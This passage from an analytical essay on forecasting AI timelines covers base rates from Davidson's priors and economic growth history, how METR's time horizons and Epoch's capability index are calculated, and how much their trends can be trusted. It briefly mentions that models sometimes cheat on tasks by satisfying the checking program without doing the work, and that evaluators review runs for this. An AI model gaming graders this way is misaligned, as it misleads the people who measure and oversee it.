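| 1/300 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes a large difference only for someone who thought AGI would be easy. The ancient start seems to support scepticism decisively because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern ones. His calendar-year estimate for 2036 then fell from 4.2% to about 3%.

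One commenter on *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Certainly nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when so many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. This made success much less likely in the early years and slightly more likely in the later ones. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred.

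This answers the objection only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain. If the forecaster knew that three independent breakthroughs were missing, and each had the 20% chance that Laplace's rule gave in 2020, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 0.8%. People who expect AGI late often believe something like this. They need to argue that the missing breakthroughs are independent, since one advance in general learning methods could supply several at once.

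The reference class is harder to test. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. People have flown to the Moon but may never achieve immortality. AGI resembles all of these in some respects, and no calculation can determine which respects matter.

Such broad comparisons also can't distinguish between similar milestones. LEAP's AGI is probably somewhat easier than Davidson's because its requirements on skill and cost are looser, but nobody can say whether that should raise 1/300 to 1/250 or to 1/150.

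The formula's most serious weakness is that it ignores visible progress. Its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell between 2020 and 2026, and would have fallen by the same amount if AI had not improved at all. Davidson left this evidence out so that forecasters could add it separately. In 2021 he thought it should lower the estimate for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Five years later, the AI Futures forecasters use the same kind of evidence to argue for probabilities many times higher than the base rate.

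### Economic growth as a second comparison

Economic history provides a different kind of base rate. If AGI could do most people's work, economic growth might speed up enormously, so we can ask how often growth has sped up that much before.

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) considers whether it could grow by 30% a year this century, doubling every two or three years. Growth has accelerated a great deal over the past 10,000 years, and 3% a year would have seemed as absurd to a medieval farmer as 30% does to anyone who has lived only with modern growth.

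Those who take acceleration seriously explain it with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and tools, which increased output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, because extra output no longer meant extra workers and inventors. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Machines that could replace workers might restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more of them.

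Sceptics point out that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during that time without a lasting acceleration in growth, so they argue that forecasters should hesitate to predict that the next technology will be different. On this view, if AGI would cause 30% growth, and such growth is very unlikely, then AGI must be unlikely too.

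That last argument depends on how sure we are that AGI would have this effect:

P(AGI) ≤ P(explosive growth) ÷ P(explosive growth if AGI)

Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 2% chance by some date. If they are certain that AGI would cause it by then, they can't give AGI more than a 2% chance. If they think laws, slow adoption or shortages of materials would prevent AGI from causing it four times out of five, the limit rises to 10%. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require it to do physical work or anyone to buy it, so AGI could arrive without causing explosive growth, and the limit is weak.

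A century of steady growth also leaves the chance of explosive growth uncertain. By the end of 2026, the world will have gone about 126 years since 1900 without it. The formula then gives a 7% chance for the next ten years under Laplace's rule and 2% with *F* = 300. Going back further doesn't settle the question either. Two great transformations, usually taken to be farming and industry, come to one every 5,000 years if we weight the past 10,000 years equally. Davidson's limit of 1/130 a year also counts two transformations, but it is almost forty times higher because it gives more weight to periods with more technological progress.

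Economic history is more useful for checking assumptions than for producing a precise number. It gives no good reason to treat either continued 3% growth or a sudden acceleration as the obvious default.

### What a base rate is worth once there are trend charts

For the running example, the formula gives these starting probabilities, counting from the end of 2026. The middle column assumes that AI research continues to advance by two and a half ordinary research years per calendar year.

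| AGI by the end of | Calendar years, *F* = 300 | Research effort, *F* = 300 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2035 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 2050 | 6% | 11% | 25% |

The example uses the research-effort column because it is easy to calculate and gave almost the same answer for 2036 as Davidson's full mixture. The number of AI researchers can't grow by 11% a year indefinitely, so the 2050 figure is rounded down. The starting probabilities are 2%, 5% and 10%.

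The LEAP survey implies a chance of about 40% by 2050, four times the base rate. The two numbers can differ without either being a mistake, because the panellists know what AI systems can do and the formula doesn't include that information. But a forecaster who ends up near 40% should be able to name the evidence that justifies the increase.

The stronger that evidence is, the less the base rate matters. If the evidence multiplies the odds by ten, a starting probability of 2.6% rises to 21% and one of 12% rises to 58%. If it multiplies the odds by a thousand, they rise to 96% and 99%. Davidson accepts that his method is of little use when people can measure both how far they have to go and how fast they are moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters have good measurements of speed but don't agree on the distance, so they should still give the base rate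 some weight when they combine the evidence, and more for 2050 than for 2030.

Forecasters who adjust a base rate for trends risk counting the same evidence twice. The versions based on researchers and computing power give higher probabilities because those inputs have grown quickly, and that growth also helps produce the trends in AI performance. Someone who starts from a computing-based 15% and then raises it because of a chart driven by computing power has counted some of that growth twice. The calendar-year version is cruder but largely avoids this problem.

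The most common misuse of base rates is choosing the reference class after seeing the answer. Someone who expects AGI late can compare it with alchemy, while someone who expects it soon can compare it with chess and Go, which computers mastered. Each then gets a number that appears to confirm what they already thought. It helps to write down several classes before calculating anything and to keep all of them afterwards. A class should be dropped only for a reason that would apply equally if its number were convenient.

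Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes adjusted his inputs according to whether the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable. This is a fair way to reject Laplace's rule, since a 91% chance of AGI by 1966 was unreasonable whatever one thinks about 2036. But rejecting a first-year chance because the resulting probability for 2036 looked too high or too low would be circular, since the base rate is supposed to supply that probability.

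## What the trend charts measure

Base rates don't account for how much AI has improved, so forecasters use trend charts to see that. The best known chart shows METR's time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Another shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks (standard tests). METR's chart is so influential that some people say it is holding up the global stock market, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Each point on either chart is an estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and on a fitted curve.

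### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has complete instructions and an answer that a computer can check. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

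Next, METR finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a test of the task.

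The people timed on these tasks come to each one without background knowledge, like new employees. When METR gave contractors some jobs its own staff had already done at work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A "two-hour task" might therefore take much less than two hours for someone who knows the project.

METR then gives the AI model tools, runs it six times on every task and looks for cheating, such as a trick that satisfies the checking program without doing the work. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

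P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate plotted against the logarithm of *t* is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%.

Suppose an invented model attempts ten tasks of each length in the table below, six times each.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
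|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 54 | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 45 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 44 | 73% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 27 | 45% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 22 | 37% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 10% | 11% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is two hours. At the 80% horizon, (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals 1/4, so *t* is 30 minutes. The model succeeded in only 75% of its runs on 30-minute tasks, but the curve is fitted to its results at all task lengths.

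A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. When the AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

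### The values from 2023 to 2026

METR has changed its suite twice and corrected its calculations once since it introduced the measure in March 2025. The table shows 50% horizons under each version.

| Model and release date | Original suite | TH1.1, January–February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected in March 2026 | TH2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 4 min | |
| o1, December 2024 | | | 40 min | |
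| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | | 14 h 30 min | about 12 h | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), spring 2026 | | | at least 16 h | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | | | | about a working week |

The corrected values for models up to Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

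METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, moved the tests to different software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that already had values. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, although the model hadn't changed. METR notes that the new values generally fall within the old error ranges, but this is only weak reassurance because those ranges were wide. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a small data set too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

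Comparing figures from different versions of the suite exaggerates progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The horizon grew fourfold on the corrected TH1.1 values, but it appears to grow more than fivefold if GPT-5's value comes from the original suite and Opus 4.6's from the corrected one.

METR introduced its latest suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer to finish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

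That is presumably a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours. Earlier horizons typically had an error of about a factor of two in each direction. Assuming the same holds for Astra, its horizon could be from 20 to 80 hours.

### Why the newest values are the least certain

Each new record comes from the part of the suite where METR has the least data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Only 14 of the roughly 170 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress at the frontier happened.

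Changes in a model's horizon depend most on the tasks near its limit, since new models already pass the easy tasks and still fail the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed all of the roughly six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and 16 hours, according to a commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The longer tasks probably happened to suit it better.

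METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe the top of that range, but its test suite had too few long tasks to rule it out. For Opus 4.6, the interval was about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

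Long tasks are also expensive to time. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for these tasks are more often guesses. TH2's longer tasks therefore leave more room to measure strong models but may make the human times less reliable.

A few changes to the invented example show what these errors can do. The results are to the nearest five minutes.

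| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h | 30 min |
| The model also solves three 16-hour tasks, in all six runs, that it had always failed | 2 h 40 min | 20 min |
| Reviewers find that all its successes on 8-hour and 16-hour tasks were cheating, and count them as failures | 1 h 35 min | 35 min |
| People actually need only half as long for the 8-hour and 16-hour tasks | 1 h 45 min | 30 min |

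In the first changed row, the model gets better but its 80% horizon falls. The curve has only one steepness parameter, so unexpected successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers short tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent check on the 50% horizon.

The cheating review depends on a judgement about what counts as cheating. METR flags suspicious runs by computer and by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. Two careful teams could disagree about a model that exploited a loophole its instructions hadn't forbidden, and so publish different horizons from the same runs. The disagreement matters most for a model near the top of the suite's range, where a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

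### Kwa's limitations and the critics

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, wrote a list of the measure's limitations for METR after seeing readers overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence didn't support. He had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because a task suite that happens to favour one will often favour the other. Still, he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

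Kwa also warns against applying the number to other work. A follow-up study found similar horizons in maths, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, task length doesn't always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether its model succeeded. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, and Kwa doesn't know why there was no correlation.

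Several of his other points concern METR's choices:

- METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models may be able to do in a year or two. It tries to be fair to both people and models, but this selection could still bias the results.
- Companies can train their models on any kind of task that a computer can grade. Such tasks may therefore overstate how well models do at work that is harder to grade.
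- Using the ordinary average of human times in place of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. The best engineers would be faster than METR's testers, while counting people's failed attempts would make the tasks longer.
- Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

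Critics outside METR have gone further. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa replies to the second point that the tasks' lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so random timing errors barely change the long-run growth rate, and even errors that increase with task length wouldn't change it much. I find this convincing for 2019 to 2024. But as METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out to Kwa, nobody has timed most of the longest tasks, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speed of progress in 2025.

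In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) praises the care that went into the tasks but calls using human time to measure difficulty a flawed premise. In METR's original data, though, human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded on different tasks. When a reader left out the shortest tasks, the share fell to about half. So human time is a useful measure, but among the tasks that matter for current models, something else explains about as much of the variation.

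Marcus made a different complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR added Mythos in May 2026. He points out that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the suite had plenty of room left at an 80% success rate. Published figures put METR's 80% horizon for Mythos at only three to four hours. But that estimate comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so the shortage of long tasks affects it too.

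A more technical criticism is that the horizon adds little to an ordinary test score, because anyone who knows the share of tasks a model solved and the lengths of all the tasks could estimate nearly the same horizon. That is true, and it helps to think of the horizon as a test score that METR has converted into human working time. Working time is easier to interpret and lets people compare models that no single test could cover, but the conversion can't correct a poor choice of tasks.

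Kwa still stands by the long-run growth rate, which he considers more important than any single model's horizon. How far into the future a forecaster can extend that trend is a separate question.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and then researchers write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI links the tests using models that have been scored on more than one.

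The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, then chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

This is also a logistic curve. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. In the following invented example, both benchmarks have *s* = 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

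| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 50% | 4 |

A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so A has an ability of 0. B's 88% on the old benchmark puts its ability two units above that benchmark's difficulty, at 2. Its 12% on the new benchmark puts its ability two units below that one's difficulty, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 4. C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its ability is also 4. A and C can now be compared, though they have no benchmark in common. The comparison depends entirely on B, so if B's makers had trained it specially for the old benchmark, the estimate of C's ability would be wrong.

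The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten, and dividing every steepness by ten, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would adding 100 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, so its lead over GPT-5 is four-fifths as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That doesn't make Astra 11% more capable than GPT-5, because the zero point is arbitrary.

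Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that represents the same increase anywhere on its scale. Test scores may put models in roughly the right order, but they don't show how much better one is than another. Stretching the upper part of the ECI scale, for example, would keep every model's rank but bend a straight trend line upwards, making progress appear to speed up.

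Some forecasters convert ECI points into METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Time horizons are easier to picture than ECI points, but the conversion carries over METR's measurement errors. It also assumes that a relationship found among the models METR tested will hold for stronger ones.

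A single score also hides differences between fields. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, as Jaeho Lee of Epoch reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. An index with a larger share of software tests could put Fable first.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In the invented example, model A scores 50% on the old benchmark and model B scores 88%. A later improvement of the same size, from an ability of 4 to 6, raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would think progress had almost stopped. On the new benchmark, B scores 12% and C scores 50%, which could look like a sudden breakthrough although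 the improvement from B to C is no larger than the one from A to B.

Faulty questions can also make progress appear to stop. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and an observer may conclude that the last few problems are especially hard for AI.

Saturation can also make AI look more capable than it is. A score near 100% shows that a model can do what was on the test, but people easily mistake it for proof that the model has mastered the whole field. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work.

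Replacing a saturated benchmark provides harder questions, but someone has to choose which skills they test. If they mostly test skills that companies are training their models on, progress will look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, where computers can easily check answers. It cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

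### Questions to ask of any chart

It helps to check what a chart's axis measures and whether its scale is linear or logarithmic. METR's chart shows how long humans take on tasks that AI completes with 50% reliability, mostly in three technical fields. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so no particular point on METR's axis corresponds to it. Nor would an ECI score of 200, because the index compares models with one another.

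A chart with 30 models contains less information than 30 separate experiments would, because all the models attempt the same tasks and several may be versions of one system. If the six tasks of a certain length are unusually easy for AI, every model that reaches that length will look more capable than it is. METR's chart and the ECI aren't fully independent evidence either, since both rely heavily on programming tests.

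People select both the tasks and the models that appear on a trend chart. METR says that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and may skip a release. After the May 2026 update, the chart still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A long stretch without a new record therefore doesn't prove that progress has slowed, because METR may not have measured the newest models.

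A forecaster should measure a trend using values from a single version of the test suite, after checking them for corrections. If the newest models have been tested only on a new suite, some older models need to have been tested on it too. Otherwise, part of the apparent jump may come from the change of test. GPT-5's measured horizon, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when the suite changed.

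## Extending a short trend line

Anyone with a starting value, a target and a doubling time can extend a trend by hand, but it is harder to know how far to trust the result. METR's fast recent trend covers only about three years, and a small change in the doubling time or the shape of the curve can move a distant projected date by years.

### The calculation

METR estimated in spring 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose it was exactly 16 hours in mid-March. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, so the horizon must double 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4) to reach it. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which takes 7.0 doublings. The wait for each is the number of doublings times the doubling time.

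| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |

The fastest and slowest lines reach a working month 13 months apart and a working year 27 months apart. An error in the starting value shifts the date by the same amount however far the line is extended. METR's interval for Mythos ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. At 131 days each, those doublings add about a year of uncertainty to both dates. With both kinds of error, the working month could come between August 2026 and August 2028, and the working year between June 2027 and September 2030.

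METR's newer test suite, TH2, gives a later starting point. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of roughly 40 hours on TH2, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach a working month after 2.1 doublings, in April 2027, and a working year after 5.6, in May 2028. If Astra's true horizon is half or twice as long, both dates move 3.6 months later or earlier, respectively.

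Astra also provides a rough test of the three lines in the table. Extending them from Mythos to September 2026 gives horizons of 61, 40 and 28 hours. The middle line matches Astra's estimate almost exactly, but all three fall within its likely range of 20 to 80 hours. With errors that large, the fastest and slowest lines would take about ten months to separate clearly, and the two fastest would take about 18 months.

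None of these dates is a date for AGI, and the lines stop making sense if extended far enough. By the end of 2030, Astra's 40 hours would grow to about four working years with a 207-day doubling time, and to more than 400 with a 3.6-month doubling time. By the end of 2035, the faster line reaches tens of millions of working years, and no human task is that long. For the running example, the extrapolation can therefore help estimate the 2030 probability, but it provides almost no direct evidence about 2050.

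### Which stretch of data to use

METR's doubling time depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. Its original study covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of about seven months. When METR (2026) introduced the TH1.1 suite, it gave separate doubling times for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024. Jonas Moss then reanalysed the TH1.1 data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

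| Estimate | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Moss, TH1.1 | up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) | 7 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, TH2 | published November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

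The slow case in the calculation above, 207 days, is between METR's two figures for the whole period since 2019. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by at most a third of a doubling, so it lengthens the 89-day figure by only a few days.

A forecaster who fits the whole period assumes that the growth rate from 2019 to 2023 is still relevant to 2027, while one who fits only the data since 2024 assumes that the rate has changed permanently. The shorter window gives a more up-to-date rate but a noisier one. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and the measured horizons at the two ends of the window could each be wrong by a factor of two. Over three years there are nine true doublings, and the forecaster would measure between seven and eleven, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 to 5.1 months. Over one year there are only three, and the forecaster would measure between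 one and five, which gives a doubling time of 2.4 to 12 months. Real fits are more precise than this because they use all the models in the window, and errors that affect every model equally cancel out.

A short window can easily make a trend appear to accelerate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Someone who treated those two months as the new doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 130 hours by September 2026, over three times Astra's. Timothy B. Lee noted in April that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

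### When a faster stretch is a real change

The speed-up in 2024 looks real. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, the ECI, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That finding used data up to December 2025, so later models provide a fresh test. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with Astra 13 months later, again about 15 points a year.

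Epoch's figures also agree with METR's. As a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year implies a doubling time of four months, and the earlier rate of about eight points a year implies seven or eight months. The agreement is reassuring, although the two measures aren't fully independent.

It is less clear that progress sped up again in late 2025. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. By the same rule of thumb, that is a doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 4.3, a difference too small to mean much over such a short period.

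The evidence from Anthropic is stronger but harder to check. METR, which had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, found that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranged more widely, from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it themselves.

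A single company can also improve faster than the frontier by catching up with it. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up. A forecaster who wants to know when anyone will reach a milestone should therefore use the trend in the best model available at each date, regardless of which company made it.

Even if the jump in Anthropic's scores is real, their future growth rate depends on whether the jump was a one-off step or a lasting change of slope. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a step at Mythos with no other change, but thinks the internal models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with other trend lines and finds that a step at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the points well.

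These accounts lead to different forecasts. With a four-month doubling time, a one-off jump of two doublings brings every later date forward by eight months. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate cuts every remaining wait almost in half, so a six-year wait becomes a little over three. A few more models released without another jump would help distinguish the two accounts.

*METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's TH2 figure from November 2026 is still 10 times a year. This counts somewhat against an early slowdown, although a doubling time fitted over several years would be slow to show one.

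### How quickly forecast errors grow

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied this problem for technology in general in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. They tested their approach on 53 technologies by making forecasts from points in the past and comparing them with what happened next. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past steps and extends it *τ* steps into the future, then

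Variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of one random shock. The formula has two parts:

1. Each future step adds a new shock. The variances of independent shocks add up, which gives *K*²*τ*.
2. The forecaster's estimate of the growth rate is also wrong, with variance *K*²/*m*. That error repeats at every step, so after *τ* steps it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large, which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

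The two parts are equal when *τ* = *m*. So if someone extends three years of data by more than three years, their ignorance of the true growth rate is a bigger problem than future surprises.

The table applies the formula to time horizons in half-year steps, using a typical half-year shock of half a doubling for illustration. The entries are standard errors in doublings.

| Forecast made for | Using data since 2024 (6 steps) | Using data since 2019 (16 steps) |
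|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 years ahead | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 years ahead | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 years ahead | 4.7 | 3.4 |

At four months per doubling, the largest error in the table is about 19 months, which is far too small for a ten-year AI forecast. The formula assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes, but it has probably changed once since 2019. That also weakens the case for using the longer series, because 16 steps give a more precise estimate than six only if all 16 came from the same trend. For AI, the formula's result is best read as a lower limit on the error.

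### Testing an S-curve

An exponential curve and an S-curve look nearly the same until the S-curve starts to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support an S-curve just as well. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

The paper's simplest S-curve reached its inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, on 6 June 2025. A curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so doubling the horizons of models released around then gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. On METR's original suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). That puts the ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours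 49 minutes on the same suite before the paper appeared in February 2026. The Opus 4.5 measurement was uncertain, but Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours and Mythos at 16 or more.

The paper's second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. The curves' inflection points are November 2024 for the basic language model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

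This forecast also looks too low. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about seven hours in July 2026 on the original suite, or nine on the corrected TH1.1 values. Once reasoning had passed its midpoint, the combined curve could do little more than double, which implies a ceiling below 20 hours. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September is well above that, although it comes from a different suite. METR's original exponential was also too low, by a similar amount in July.

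The S-curve seemed to fit the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But that error is calculated from horizons on a linear scale, where a 20-minute miss on the newest model counts far more than a tenfold miss on GPT-2. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple S-curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

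They also said they were offering an alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Part of their argument still holds, even though the dates they predicted were wrong. If several technologies each follow an S-curve and multiply each other's effects, the total can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Extending METR's line then means betting on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Past breakthroughs make that bet reasonable, but they don't guarantee another.

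### Curves that fit the past equally well

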